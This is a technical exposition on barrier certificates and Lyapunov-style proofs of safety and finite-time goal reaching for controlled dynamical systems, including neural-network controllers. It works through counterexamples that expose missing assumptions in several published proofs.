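In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) analyse the mirror image of this example and trace it to the 2004 paper that introduced barrier certificates. The gradient condition is still easy to forget. Ames and colleagues note that their own 2017 theorem on control barrier functions omitted it, although the proof relied on Nagumo's theorem.

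The strict inequality in the definition of a barrier function avoids the problem. If Ḃ < 0 at every state with B = 0, the gradient can't vanish there, since that would make Ḃ zero. Zhao and colleagues use this form for their neural barrier functions. It is a special case of Theorem 3 in Nagumo's paper, which uses Dini derivatives and so also covers functions with corners, such as ReLU networks. (Zhao and colleagues avoid corners in B anyway, by replacing max(0, s) with the smooth function 0.5s + √(0.25s² + 0.0001).)

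The invariance theorem for Ω_c is an instance of the strict form with B = V − c, because the decrease condition gives Ḃ ≤ −λc < 0 wherever B = 0. To show only that no trajectory leaves |x| ≤ 1.5 in the one-neuron example, we could therefore check just x = 1.5 and x = −1.5, where V̇ is about −0.93. We need the decrease condition at the other states to get the exponential bound, which we use to prove that trajectories reach the goal.

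The strict form rejects some invariant sets. In Panja and Platzer's disc example, a trajectory on the unit circle stays on it forever. The disc is invariant, but the strict form rejects it because B = r² − 1 has Ḃ = 0 on the boundary. An arbitrarily small outward error in the velocity would push the state out of such a set. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a stricter kind of invariance, in which trajectories stay in the set for a short time even with small errors added to the velocity.

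### Letting the barrier function rise

In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) restates the version for continuous motion, which requires Ḃ ≤ 0 on the whole domain. B then never increases along a trajectory, so a trajectory can't go from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. This argument holds even where the gradient of B is zero.

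The 2004 condition is stronger than safety alone requires, because it makes every sublevel set of B invariant, including small ones deep inside the safe region that a safe system might need to leave. Ames and colleagues call it overly strong for this reason. A Lyapunov function also has this property, but there it is useful because the aim is to reach a goal. In the disc example, B = r² − 1 increases at every state strictly inside the disc except the centre, so it fails the 2004 condition even though the disc is invariant.

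The remedy is to let B rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

Ḃ ≤ −β(B),

where β is a function of one number with β(0) = 0. With β(s) = s/2, for example, B may rise at a rate of up to 5 where B = −10, up to 0.5 where B = −1, and not at all where B = 0. The disc satisfies the condition with equality for β(s) = s − s³.

Dai and colleagues credit Kong and co-authors with the linear case of this condition, Ḃ ≤ γB for a real number γ, and generalise it to Ḃ ≤ ψ(B) for any analytic ψ such that solutions of z' = ψ(z) that start at or below zero stay there. For ψ(z) = az + bz² with a < 0, they show that solutions stay there by solving the equation explicitly. This also follows from uniqueness, since z = 0 is a solution and no other solution can cross it. The control barrier functions that Ames and co-authors refined in 2017 use a strictly increasing β.

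*Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (Wang, Han and Egerstedt, 2018) computed both kinds of certificate for the system x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, with one disc of starting states and another of unsafe states. Relaxing the condition to let B rise made the region certified as safe much larger.

The table compares the four forms. In each case, B must also be positive on the edge of the domain, or the trajectory may escape there, as it did with x' = −1.

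| Condition | Where it must hold | What else the proof needs | Can B rise inside the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ḃ ≤ 0 | whole domain | nothing | no |
| Ḃ < 0 | where B = 0 | nothing | yes |
| Ḃ ≤ 0 | where B = 0 | ∇B ≠ 0 there, F locally Lipschitz | yes |
| Ḃ ≤ −β(B) | where B = 0 and just outside | no solution of z' = −β(z) rises above zero from z(0) = 0 | yes |

The last form needs no condition on the gradient, because its proof compares B(x(t)) with z(t) and never mentions the direction of the boundary. This makes it useful for sets with corners. Konda and colleagues consider the linear system x₁' = −ax₁ + bx₂, x₂' = cx₁ − dx₂, where a, b, c and d are nonnegative constants, and the set where x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which consists of two opposite quadrants of the plane. With B = −x₁x₂,

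Ḃ = −(a + d)B − bx₂² − cx₁² ≤ −(a + d)B,

so the set is invariant. The gradient of B is zero at the origin, where the quadrants meet, so the gradient version of Nagumo's theorem doesn't apply.

The comparison condition does not exclude any well-behaved invariant set. Konda and colleagues prove that if the set B ≤ 0 is invariant, F is locally Lipschitz, B is twice continuously differentiable with a nonzero gradient where B = 0, and the bands |B| ≤ δ are compact, then the condition holds for some locally Lipschitz β. For s near zero, −β(s) can be the largest value of Ḃ among the states with B = s.

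### When the comparison solution has to be unique

If β(0) = 0, then z = 0 solves the comparison equation z' = −β(z). The safety proof also requires that no other solution starts at zero and becomes positive. Konda and colleagues determine exactly which continuous functions β rule out such a solution. The answer depends only on β at zero and at small positive arguments, which correspond to states on the boundary of the safe set and just outside it. An escaping trajectory has to pass through such states.

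If β(0) > 0, z starts to fall immediately. If β(0) = 0 and β is nonnegative for small positive arguments, z can't rise while it is slightly positive, so it can't become positive. This depends only on the sign of β, so β can be arbitrarily steep. Other solutions may exist, but they can only decrease, which is safe. A β that takes both signs arbitrarily close to zero is also safe, because a rising solution would have to pass a level at which it must fall.

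Uniqueness matters when β is negative just above zero, so that z' = −β(z) pushes upward. The time that z takes to climb from a small δ to a level s is

∫ dr/|β(r)|, taken from δ to s.

The safe set is invariant if the time z takes to rise from δ to s grows without limit as δ shrinks to zero, because then z can never leave zero. For β(r) = −Lr this time is ln(s/δ)/L, which grows without limit. The same is true of every locally Lipschitz β with β(0) = 0, because |β(r)| is at most Lr near zero. The condition fails for x' = 1 and B = x³. Here Ḃ = 3|B|^(2/3), so β(r) = −3r^(2/3) for positive r, and the time tends to the finite value s^(1/3). The comparison equation then has the solution z = t³, which is how B grows along the trajectory from x = 0.

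The Lipschitz condition is sufficient but not necessary. For x' = −|x| and the safe set x ≥ 0, Konda and colleagues construct a smooth barrier function that equals e^(−1/|x|) at negative x. There Ḃ = B|ln B|, which no Lipschitz β can match near zero, but the certificate is valid because the integral of 1/(r|ln r|) diverges at zero.

The counterexample to Panja and Platzer's definition showed that checking the inequality only inside the safe set is not enough. This remains true when β is increasing. In the same example, x' = 1 and B = x³, and we can choose β(s) to be 3s^(2/3) for positive s and −3|s|^(2/3) for negative s, with β(0) = 0. This β is strictly increasing and has the required sign. For x ≤ 0, Ḃ = 3x² = −β(B), so the condition holds at every safe state, yet the system crosses the boundary. Just outside, the inequality requires B to fall at a rate of at least 3x², but B rises at the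 rate 3x².

A strictly increasing β also makes the safe set attractive. Outside the set, Ḃ ≤ −β(B) < 0, so if noise or a modelling error pushes the state out, B decreases and, as Ames and colleagues show, the state returns toward the set. Some invariant sets are not attractive. For x' = x, the set x ≥ 0 is invariant, but a state slightly below zero moves away from it. If B = −x, then Ḃ = B, which is positive outside the set, so no increasing β can satisfy Ḃ ≤ −β(B) there. The decreasing function β(s) = −s satisfies it everywhere and is Lipschitz, which is enough to prove that the set is invariant.

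## Why must the trajectory enter the goal set, and how soon?

A trajectory that stays in Ω_c could still circle there forever without reaching the goal. To prove that it arrives, we use V's guaranteed rate of decrease and the limit on how far V can decrease.

*Entry theorem.* Let X, F and V be as in the invariance theorem, with V > c on the boundary of X and at every unsafe state in X. Let a < c be a level such that the goal set contains every state in X with V ≤ a. Suppose that

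V̇ ≤ −α(V) at every state in X with a ≤ V ≤ c,

where α is continuous and positive on [a, c]. Then every trajectory that starts in Ω_c enters the goal set no later than

T = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from a to c,

and touches no unsafe state before it does.

*Proof.* For v between a and c, let H(v) be the integral of ds/α(s) from a to v. This is the time that the comparison equation z' = −α(z) takes to bring z from v down to a. While v(t) = V(x(t)) is between a and c, the chain rule gives

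d/dt H(v(t)) = v'(t)/α(v(t)) ≤ −1.

Since V̇ < 0 at the level c, the trajectory stays in Ω_c and touches no unsafe state, as in the invariance theorem. So H(v(t)) drops by at least 1 per unit of time for as long as v is above a. H starts at T or less and is positive while v is above a. Therefore v reaches a by time T. ∎

If a trajectory starts below level c, V(x(0)) can replace c in the formula. The proof doesn't use the decrease condition where V < a. This is convenient because the condition is hard for solvers to check near an equilibrium, where both V and V̇ tend to zero.

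The table gives T for the usual decrease conditions. The last column applies each one to the one-neuron system with V = x², c = 2.25 and a = 0.01, using a constant close to the best one that holds for 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.5.

| Decrease condition | Time from level c to level a | Is the time to level 0 finite? | One-neuron system |
|---|---|---|---|
| V̇ ≤ −ε | (c − a)/ε | yes, c/ε | 113 (ε = 0.0198) |
| V̇ ≤ −kV^μ, with 0 < μ < 1 | (c^(1−μ) − a^(1−μ))/(k(1−μ)) | yes, c^(1−μ)/(k(1−μ)) | 14.1 (μ = 1/2, k = 0.198) |
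| V̇ ≤ −λV | (1/λ) ln(c/a) | no | 13.1 (λ = 0.413) |
| V̇ ≤ −α(V) | ∫ ds/α(s) from a to c | if the integral from 0 to c is finite | 3.9 (best α) |

All four bounds are correct, and the trajectory from x = 1.5 takes about 3.9 time units. The exponential condition gives a bound of 13.1 because it applies the slowest relative rate, 0.413, to the whole descent, although V falls at a relative rate of 1.05 when x = 1 and 1.70 when x = 0.5. The constant-rate condition gives an even looser bound because V = x² is nearly flat close to the goal, so the smallest rate of decrease, at x = 0.1, is far below the typical rate.

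Splitting the descent into bands, each with its own λ, tightens the time bound without any new theory. With λ = 0.413 from x = 1.5 to x = 1 and λ = 1.046 from x = 1 to x = 0.1, the bounds for the two bands are 2.0 and 4.4, or 6.4 in total. Splitting again at x = 0.5 lowers the total to 5.2. As the bands get narrower, the total approaches the integral in the last row, where α(s) is the smallest rate of decrease of V among the states with V = s.

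In this example the integral gives the exact time because the only two states at each level, x and −x, behave identically. With more state variables, V may fall quickly at one state and slowly at another on the same level, and α has to use the slower rate. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (Bingöl, 2026), a review of methods that guarantee a convergence time, also notes that even an exact scalar integral may give a conservative time for the physical system.

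The proof also shows that a certificate for any of the four conditions can be converted into a constant-rate certificate. The function H(V(x)) has the same level sets as V between a and c, but it decreases at a rate of at least 1. For the exponential condition, it is ln(V/a)/λ. Changing from one condition to another therefore changes only the values assigned to the contours, and the best choice is to assign each contour its longest remaining time.

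### Approaching the goal without arriving

Of the first three conditions, only the exponential one gives an infinite time to level zero. This matters when the goal is the set V ≤ 0.

For the one-neuron system, let D(x) be the squared distance from x to the goal |x| ≤ 0.1. So D is zero on the goal and (|x| − 0.1)² outside it. D is continuously differentiable, and the goal is exactly the set D ≤ 0. Over the starts |x| ≤ 1.5,

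Ḋ ≤ −0.443D.

The comparison theorem gives D ≤ 1.96e^(−0.443t), which is positive at every time, so it doesn't prove that the trajectory enters the goal.

The inequality alone can't prove that the trajectory enters the goal set, because it also holds for a system with a trajectory that never enters its goal. One example is x' = −x with the goal [−1, 0]. For positive x, the squared distance to this goal is D = x², so Ḋ = −2D and the inequality holds. But the trajectory from x = 1 is e^(−t), which approaches the goal without ever entering it.

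For the one-neuron system there is a stronger inequality. Everywhere between |x| = 0.1 and |x| = 1.5, the state moves toward the goal at a speed of at least 0.099, and therefore

Ḋ ≤ −0.198√D.

This inequality is the second row of the table with μ = 1/2, so D reaches zero within 1.4/0.099, or about 14.1 time units. The system x' = −x does not satisfy such an inequality, because its speed tends to zero at the edge of the goal.

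The other remedy is to aim for a positive level of D. With the exponential inequality for D, we can prove that the trajectory enters the slightly larger set |x| ≤ 0.11, where D ≤ 0.0001, within 22.3 time units. Each further tenfold reduction of the margin around the goal adds 10.4 time units. With V = x², the edge of the goal is at the positive level 0.01, so the exponential condition could give a bound of 13.1.

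Bingöl makes this distinction for systems with a constant disturbance. Suppose that

V̇ ≤ −√V + 1, with V(0) = 9.

The right side is zero at V = 1. If the inequality holds with equality, V tends to 1 but never reaches it, so we can guarantee entry in finite time into any sublevel set larger than V ≤ 1, but not into V ≤ 1 itself. For example, where V ≥ 4, half of √V is enough to cancel the disturbance, which leaves V̇ ≤ −√V/2. From the table, V then falls to 4 within (3 − 2)/(1/4) = 4 time units, and integrating 1/(√s − 1) directly gives a tighter bound of 3.4.

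### Can a neural controller reach a point exactly?

If the closed-loop system is locally Lipschitz and the goal is a single equilibrium x* (a state where F = 0), no certificate, including a better one than those in the first two rows of the table, can prove that a trajectory from any other state reaches x* in finite time. Suppose a trajectory reached x* at time T. The constant solution x(t) = x* is also there at time T. The solution backward in time from x* is unique, so the trajectory must have been at x* all along.

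Networks of tanh or ReLU neurons are Lipschitz. If the dynamics f are also Lipschitz, such a controller can steer the state toward an equilibrium but can't bring it there in finite time from any other state. So V̇ ≤ −kV^μ with μ < 1 can't hold all the way down to an equilibrium where V is zero. The constant-rate condition also fails there, because the gradient of a differentiable V is zero at its minimum. Neither problem arises for the function D above, because its zero set is an interval and the trajectory crosses the edge of that interval at a positive speed.

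Controllers that reach an equilibrium exactly use feedback that isn't Lipschitz there, such as u = −k sign(x)√|x|. Bingöl describes this loss of regularity as part of how they work and warns that it causes problems in practice. The feedback is infinitely steep at zero, and a smoothed version brings the state only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Several related guarantees have similar names. *Finite-time stability* usually means that the equilibrium is stable and every trajectory near it arrives in a finite time, which may depend on the start. An older use of the same term requires only that the state stay below some bound during a given period, with no arrival at all. *Fixed-time stability* adds one time limit for all starts. A sufficient condition is

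V̇ ≤ −k₁V^μ − k₂V^ν, with μ < 1 < ν.

While V is above 1, we keep only the second term, which brings V down to 1 within 1/(k₂(ν − 1)) from any starting value. We then keep only the first term, which brings V from 1 to 0 within 1/(k₁(1 − μ)). With k₁ = k₂ = 1, μ = 1/2 and ν = 2, these bounds add up to 3 time units, however large V(0) is. A bound that doesn't depend on V(0) adds little for a certificate checked on a bounded domain, because V(0) ≤ c already limits the start and every bound in the table applies to all of Ω_c.

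In *prescribed-time* control, the designer chooses the arrival time T and makes the feedback stronger as that time approaches. For example, x' = −x/(T − t) has the solution x(0)(1 − t/T), which tends to zero as t approaches T, while the factor 1/(T − t) grows without limit. A network that receives only the state as input cannot implement this feedback, because the feedback also depends on t.

### From a negative derivative to a fixed rate

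Many papers verify only that V̇ < 0 outside the goal, without specifying a rate of decrease. Whether this is enough depends on the set of states between the starting level and the goal.

Let K be the set of states in X with a ≤ V ≤ c. If X is closed and bounded, so is K, and the continuous function V̇ therefore has a largest value on K. If V̇ is negative everywhere on K, that value is −ε for some ε > 0, and by the first row of the table the trajectory enters the goal set within time (c − a)/ε. This argument proves that ε exists but doesn't give its value, so a numerical deadline requires checking V̇ ≤ −ε on K for a stated ε.

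Without compactness, V can keep falling and level off above the goal. Take the system

x' = −xe^(−y), y' = 1,

in which y is a clock and the feedback fades as time passes. With V = x², V̇ = −2x²e^(−y), which is negative wherever x is not zero. But the trajectory from x = 1, y = 0 satisfies

x(t) = e^(−(1 − e^(−t))),

which tends to 1/e, or about 0.37. V therefore tends to 0.135 and never reaches the goal level 0.01. The sets between two levels of V are unbounded in y, and V̇ gets arbitrarily close to zero far out along them. Restricting the domain to 0 ≤ y ≤ 10 doesn't rescue the proof. The trajectory then leaves through the side y = 10, where V isn't above c.

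K must also include its edge. In the example x' = −x with the goal [−1, 0], the function V = x has V̇ = −x, which is negative at every state to the right of the goal. But the set of those states is not closed, because it excludes x = 0, an equilibrium on the edge of the goal where V̇ is zero. The rate of decrease therefore tends to zero as the trajectory approaches the goal. The proof needs V̇ < 0 on the edge as well, or a fixed minimum rate of decrease ε at every state with a < V ≤ c.

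A small training error can produce this situation. Suppose training produces the one-neuron controller u = −2 tanh(x) + 0.1. The constant 0.1 moves the equilibrium from 0 to about 0.1007, just outside the goal |x| ≤ 0.1. Every trajectory that approaches from the right then stops short of the goal by less than 0.001. A simulation plot would look successful, but a check that V̇ < 0 from level 0.01 to level 2.25 would fail at the equilibrium.

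*An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2020) requires either a fixed rate or a compact set to prove that a trajectory enters the goal set, and it corrects several published arguments.

### A certificate with two functions

So far, a single function has needed both a sublevel set that contains no unsafe states and low values only inside the goal. It may be easier to use two functions when the safe set and the route to the goal have different shapes.

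Xue (2023), in *Reach-avoid Controllers Synthesis for Safety Critical Systems*, does this with a function h that describes the safe set and a function w that measures progress. The safe set C is open and bounded, with h > 0 inside and h = 0 on its edge. Xue uses the conditions to choose a controller. For a controller that is already fixed, they become two inequalities for the closed-loop system:

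ḣ ≥ 0 and ẇ ≥ h,

at every state in C outside the goal set and on the edges of that region.

The proof is short. Since h never decreases before entry, h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) > 0, and the trajectory can't reach the edge of C. Since w grows at least as fast as h,

w(x(t)) − w(x(0)) ≥ h(x(0)) t.

But w is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so it has a maximum w_max there and can't grow forever. The trajectory must therefore enter the goal no later than

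(w_max − w(x(0)))/h(x(0)).

The function w only has to keep increasing until the trajectory reaches the goal. It need not be positive, and it need not be zero at the goal. The time limit grows without bound as the starting state approaches the edge of C and h approaches zero. Xue calls the pair an *asymptotic* guidance-barrier function, although the proof shows that the trajectory arrives in finite time.

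Choosing w = h/λ, with λ > 0, turns the second inequality into ḣ ≥ λh, which implies the first. This is Xue's exponential version. Unlike the similar-looking exponential decrease condition, it proves arrival, because h grows exponentially away from zero instead of shrinking toward it. Since h ≥ h(x(0))e^(λt) and h can't exceed its maximum h_max, the trajectory enters the goal set within time (1/λ) ln(h_max/h(x(0))).

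Both versions require h to rise or stay level until arrival, and this can be impossible. In Xue's example, the system is

x' = −x + 0.3, y' = −y + u.

The safe set is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the goal is the disc of radius 0.1 around (0.3, 0). The natural choice h = 1 − x² − y² equals 1 at the origin but is below 0.96 everywhere in the goal, so h must decrease along any trajectory from the origin to the goal. Yet with u = 0 every trajectory moves straight toward (0.3, 0), and those that start in the safe set stay in it.

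A third version, which Xue calls *lax*, allows for this. It requires ḣ ≥ −βh, for some β ≥ 0, only in a band along the edge of the safe set, and it replaces the second inequality with ẇ > 0. The region outside the goal, including its edges, is compact, so ẇ is at least some δ > 0 there, and the same argument as before shows that the trajectory enters the goal. In the example, w can be minus the squared distance to (0.3, 0). Then ẇ = −2w, so the distance shrinks like e^(−t). The farthest start is 1.3 away and enters the goal within ln(13) ≈ 2.6 time units. Used alone, −w would be an ordinary Lyapunov function whose sublevel sets are discs around (0.3, 0). The largest such disc that fits in the safe set has radius 0.7, so it would leave out many starts that the two functions together cover.

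It's tempting to relax only the safety inequality and keep ẇ ≥ h. That combination proves nothing about arrival. Take x' = −x on the safe set 0 < x < 2, with the goal 1.5 < x < 2, and let

h = 2x − x², w = x²/2 − 2x.

Then ḣ = −h + x² ≥ −h, and ẇ = 2x − x² = h, so both inequalities hold. But the state moves left from every start, and a trajectory from x = 1 never reaches the goal. As h decays toward zero, so does the guaranteed growth rate of w, and the total growth is finite. Xue therefore makes the second inequality strict when relaxing the first. At x = 0, on the edge of the safe set, ẇ is zero, so the strict inequality correctly rules out this example.

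Weaker conditions allow more controllers. For three test systems, Xue looked for the smallest change to an existing controller that would make it satisfy each version of the condition. The lax version never needed a larger change than the other two, and for a robot moving on a disc it needed a far smaller one. The resulting controllers aren't necessarily fast, since ẇ > 0 permits arbitrarily slow progress.

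### Does the trajectory stay in the goal?

Reach-while-avoid ends when the trajectory enters the goal. What happens afterwards depends on what has been checked inside the goal set.

In the one-neuron example, the goal is the sublevel set Ω_0.01, and V̇ is negative on its edge. The exit argument for Ω_2.25 therefore applies here too, so a trajectory that enters |x| ≤ 0.1 never leaves. The same holds whenever the goal is exactly a sublevel set and the decrease condition holds on its edge.

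The reach-while-avoid certificate of Edwards and colleagues allows a goal set of any shape. It is a continuously differentiable function V with three properties:

- V ≤ 0 on the initial set;
- V > 0 on the edge of the safe set, which is compact;
- V̇ ≤ −γ, for a fixed γ > 0, at every safe state that has V ≤ 0 and is outside the goal set.

Level zero replaces the level c used above, and V takes negative values along the way. If m is the lowest value of V at safe states outside the goal, the trajectory must enter the goal within time −m/γ, because otherwise V would fall below m. Edwards and colleagues note that γ is arbitrary. Doubling V doubles both γ and m, so γ alone does not measure how fast the system reaches the goal.

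None of the three properties restricts V̇ inside the goal. Suppose the system is x' = 1, which moves steadily to the right. Let the starts be [−1, −0.5], the goal [0, 2] and the safe set [−2, 3], with

V = x² − x/2 − 3/2.

V is zero at −1 and 1.5 and negative in between, so it is at most zero on the initial states. It is 3.5 and 6 at the two ends of the safe set. Outside the goal, the safe states with V ≤ 0 run from −1 up to 0, and V̇ = 2x − 1/2 is below −1/2 on them. The certificate is therefore valid. The trajectory from −1 enters the goal at t = 1, leaves it at t = 3 and becomes unsafe just after t = 4. V is −1.5 when the trajectory enters the goal and 1.5 when it leaves, and the certificate imposes no condition at the exit state because V > 0 there.

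Also requiring V < 0 on the whole goal set would exclude this. Every safe state with V = 0 would then be outside the goal, so V would be decreasing there and no trajectory could cross that level upward. A trajectory could still leave the goal, but it would remain safe and have to return within a bounded time.

Edwards and colleagues offer two certificates that a trajectory eventually remains in a *final set*, a compact region in the interior of the safe set.

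*Reach-and-stay-while-avoid* keeps one function V and adds a second level β < 0. V must exceed β on the boundary of the final set, and V̇ ≤ −γ must hold outside the final set wherever V ≤ 0 and in the final set wherever V ≥ β. The part of the final set with V ≤ β is then forward-invariant, and every trajectory enters it in finite time. A trajectory may enter and leave the final set before reaching that part. The user can't choose the invariant part in advance, since its shape depends on the V and β that the software finds.

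*Reach-avoid-remain* lets the user choose both a goal set and a larger final set around it. A reach-while-avoid certificate V proves that trajectories enter the goal. A separate barrier function B has the goal as its initial set and the edge of the final set as its unsafe set. B proves that a trajectory that has entered the goal never leaves the final set, though it may leave the goal.

| Certificate | What it proves about arrival | What it proves afterwards |
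|---|---|---|
| Reach-while-avoid | enters the chosen goal in finite time | nothing |
| Reach-and-stay-while-avoid | enters an invariant part of the final set in finite time | stays in that part |
| Reach-avoid-remain | enters the chosen goal in finite time | stays in the chosen final set |
| Stable-while-avoid | converges to an equilibrium, perhaps without reaching it | remains safe |

The last row combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier function. Edwards and colleagues' definition of stability allows an infinite arrival time, whereas the first three certificates require a finite one.

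Fossil 2.0 uses a pair of functions for reach-avoid-remain because separate functions are easier to find than one function that satisfies all the conditions. It found such pairs for two test systems with two state variables in about 25 seconds on average. For five reach-while-avoid problems with two or three state variables, the averages ranged from 1.4 to 16 seconds. On these small systems, guaranteeing that the state also remains where it should takes seconds of extra computation.

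## Do the published proofs for learned controllers hold?

Two early papers on learned controllers contain theorems that become correct once a few missing assumptions are added. But the papers' numerical checks do not establish that the trained networks satisfy the theorems' conditions, and at least one published controller violates them.

In the first paper, Jin and colleagues train a controller together with a barrier function B and a second function V, which they call Lyapunov-like. They require that

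- B ≤ 0 on the initial set, B > 0 on the unsafe set, and Ḃ ≤ −β(B) on the whole domain;
- V ≤ 0 at one or more goal states, V > 0 at every state outside the goal, and V̇ ≤ −β(V) on the whole domain.

Here β is any continuous, strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0. In training they use β(s) = s.

The second paper is by Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, and appeared a year before the survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan. It uses one function V for both safety and arrival at a goal state x*. For some constants c and λ, both positive, the conditions are

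- V(x*) = 0, and V > 0 at every other state;
- V ≤ c on the safe set and V > c on the unsafe set;
- V̇ ≤ −λV at every state other than x*.

A buffer zone that belongs to neither set lies between the safe and unsafe states, which gives training some freedom in placing the level V = c. At each moment the controller solves a small optimisation problem. Among the commands that satisfy the last condition, it picks the one closest to the command of a simpler controller. (The full version imposes the condition for several values of uncertain quantities, such as a drone's mass.)

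### The safety proofs

For safety, the appendix by Jin and colleagues cites a version of Nagumo's theorem in which the set h ≤ 0 is forward-invariant exactly when ḣ ≤ 0 wherever h = 0. This version omits the condition that ∇h ≠ 0 where h = 0, and the earlier example B = x³ shows that it is false without that condition. Their conclusion still holds as long as the trajectory stays in the domain, because the comparison proof for Ḃ ≤ −β(B) needs no gradient condition.

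The appendix applies the same theorem to V to show that no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0. The omission matters more there because the network computes V as a sum of squares, V = φ(x) · φ(x), whose gradient is zero wherever V is zero. The gradient condition therefore fails at every state in the set, so the gradient form of Nagumo's theorem can't be used. The comparison proof works for V without change.

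Both papers also assume that trajectories stay in the domain where the conditions hold. This assumption is harmless for safety in all four experiments by Jin and colleagues, because the unsafe set is a ring, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, around the starting states. A trajectory would have to cross unsafe states before it could leave the domain.

In their safety lemma, Dawson and colleagues argue that V strictly decreases until the state reaches x*, so a trajectory that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c and can't enter the unsafe set, where V > c. The argument also needs V > c on the edge of the domain. They don't state this assumption, and the set-up of one of their experiments contradicts it.

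The drone in that experiment has nine state variables: three positions, three velocities and three angles. The safe set contains the states at or above ground level whose norm is at most 3. Training samples cover angles from −π/2 to π/2. If the drone is at rest at the goal position but rolled by exactly 90 degrees, its state has a norm of about 1.57, so it is safe and must have V ≤ c. But that state is also on the edge of the sampled region, where the invariance theorem needs V > c. The paper recommends a constraint that keeps the system inside the region covered by training data. Limiting the norm to 3 doesn't do this for the angles, but declaring large angles unsafe would.

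### From a falling V to a state near the goal

The proof that the controller reaches its goal in the paper by Jin and colleagues has three steps.

1. The set A where V ≤ 0 is closed and forward-invariant.
2. The function V_A, equal to zero on A and to V elsewhere, is positive outside A and decreases there at a rate of at least β(V_A).
3. By a stability theorem of Lin, Sontag and Wang, the distance to A therefore tends to zero.

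The third step needs more than the first two provide. For the distance to shrink when V does, V has to be bounded below by some increasing function of the distance. Solutions must also exist for all time. Neither assumption is among the stated conditions, and without the first one the theorem is false. Take

x' = x, y' = 1, V = x²e^(−4y),

with the line x = 0 as the goal. V is zero on the goal and positive elsewhere, and V̇ = 2V − 4V = −2V, so every condition holds on the whole plane. But the trajectory from (1, 0) has x(t) = e^t. It moves away from the goal exponentially while V falls exponentially, because V also shrinks as y grows.

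On a closed and bounded domain, V can't tend to zero unless the trajectory approaches A. The states at distance δ or more from A form a compact set on which V is positive, so V has a positive minimum there, and a V that tends to zero eventually stays below that minimum. This argument requires the trajectory to stay in the domain, which V alone doesn't ensure. In the four experiments, the barrier function would ensure this if it were valid, so the combined theorem is better supported than the theorem about V.

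Jin and colleagues also define goal-reaching more strictly than their proof supports. They require the distance to the goal set at time t to be at most γ(d, t), where d is the distance at the start and γ(0, t) = 0, so a trajectory that starts in the goal set must stay there. But their proof bounds the distance in terms of the starting distance to A, a set that can be much smaller than the goal set. For example, the system x' = −x − y, y' = x − y spirals into the origin, and V = x² + y² satisfies V̇ = −2V. If the goal is the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), all the conditions hold, but the trajectory from (1, 0) leaves the segment immediately. The simplest repair is to require only that the distance to the goal set tend to zero.

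Even after this repair, the theorem doesn't bound the time to reach the goal. A bound exists if A lies in the interior of the goal set and the trajectory stays in a compact domain. Then, for some a > 0, every state in that domain with V ≤ a is a goal state, and V̇ ≤ −V implies that the trajectory enters the goal set within time ln(V(x(0))/a). Only the vehicle experiment has a goal set with a nonempty interior. In the other three experiments, the goal is a single state. If that state is an equilibrium, a Lipschitz closed-loop system can't reach it in finite time from any other state.

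Dawson and colleagues make a related unjustified inference in their first lemma. From V̇ ≤ −λV they conclude that the state converges to x* exponentially. The comparison theorem only shows that V decays exponentially, and V may be so flat near x* that the state converges much more slowly. For example, if x' = −x³/2 and V = e^(−1/x²), with V(0) = 0, then V̇ = −V. The trajectory from x = 1 is x(t) = 1/√(1 + t), so by t = 99, V has shrunk by a factor of e^99 but x has only fallen to 0.1.

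Quadratic bounds close this gap. If

k₁|x − x*|² ≤ V(x) ≤ k₂|x − x*|²

for positive constants k₁ and k₂, then

|x(t) − x*| ≤ √(k₂/k₁) |x(0) − x*| e^(−λt/2).

However, the paper's networks use tanh neurons, and a function built from these can't be as flat as e^(−1/x²). On a compact domain, if V is zero only at x*, it is at least a constant times some power p of the distance to x*. The state then still converges exponentially, though perhaps only at the rate λ/p. The paper's definition of success is also weaker than the lemma, since it allows a final distance of up to a tolerance δ.

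### Older arguments with the same gaps

These omissions also occur outside machine learning. Tan and Platzer used a small set of logical axioms to re-derive five published methods for proving that a system reaches a target in finite time. The methods come from Platzer (2010), Prajna and Rantzer (2005 and 2007), Ratschan and She (2010), Sogokon and Jackson (2015), and Taly and Tiwari (2010). All except Sogokon and Jackson's method needed correction.

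| Method | Reaching the target | Reaching it without leaving an allowed region |
|---|---|---|
| Platzer | correct | target and region must be both open or both closed, and the start outside the target |
| Prajna and Rantzer | a remark that drops boundedness is wrong | correct if the conditions are checked globally |
| Ratschan and She | a certain set must be compact, where the published rule asks only for closed | same correction |
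| Sogokon and Jackson | correct | correct |
| Taly and Tiwari | solutions must exist for all time | same correction |

The errors without an allowed region all come from solutions that blow up. Taly and Tiwari's rule, as published, assumes only that F is locally Lipschitz. Tan and Platzer apply it to the system

u' = u², v' = 1,

started from u = 1, v = 0, with the target v = 2. Since v grows at a constant rate of 1, the rule concludes that the system reaches the target, which would take 2 time units. But u = 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity at t = 1, and the solution ends there with v still below 1. It is tempting to ignore u, since neither the target nor the equation for v mentions it. A certificate that depends on only some of the state variables has the same weakness, because its sublevel sets are unbounded in the others.

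Requiring solutions to exist for all time fixes the rule but excludes systems that do reach their target. Tan and Platzer give the spiral

u' = −v − u(1/4 − u² − v²), v' = u − v(1/4 − u² − v²),

started from (1, 0), with the target u² + v² ≥ 2. With s = u² + v², the rotation terms cancel and

s' = 2s(s − 1/4).

Separating variables shows that s takes 2 ln(0.875/0.75) ≈ 0.31 time units to grow from 1 to 2 and 2 ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.58 to become infinite, so the trajectory reaches its target and blows up soon afterwards.

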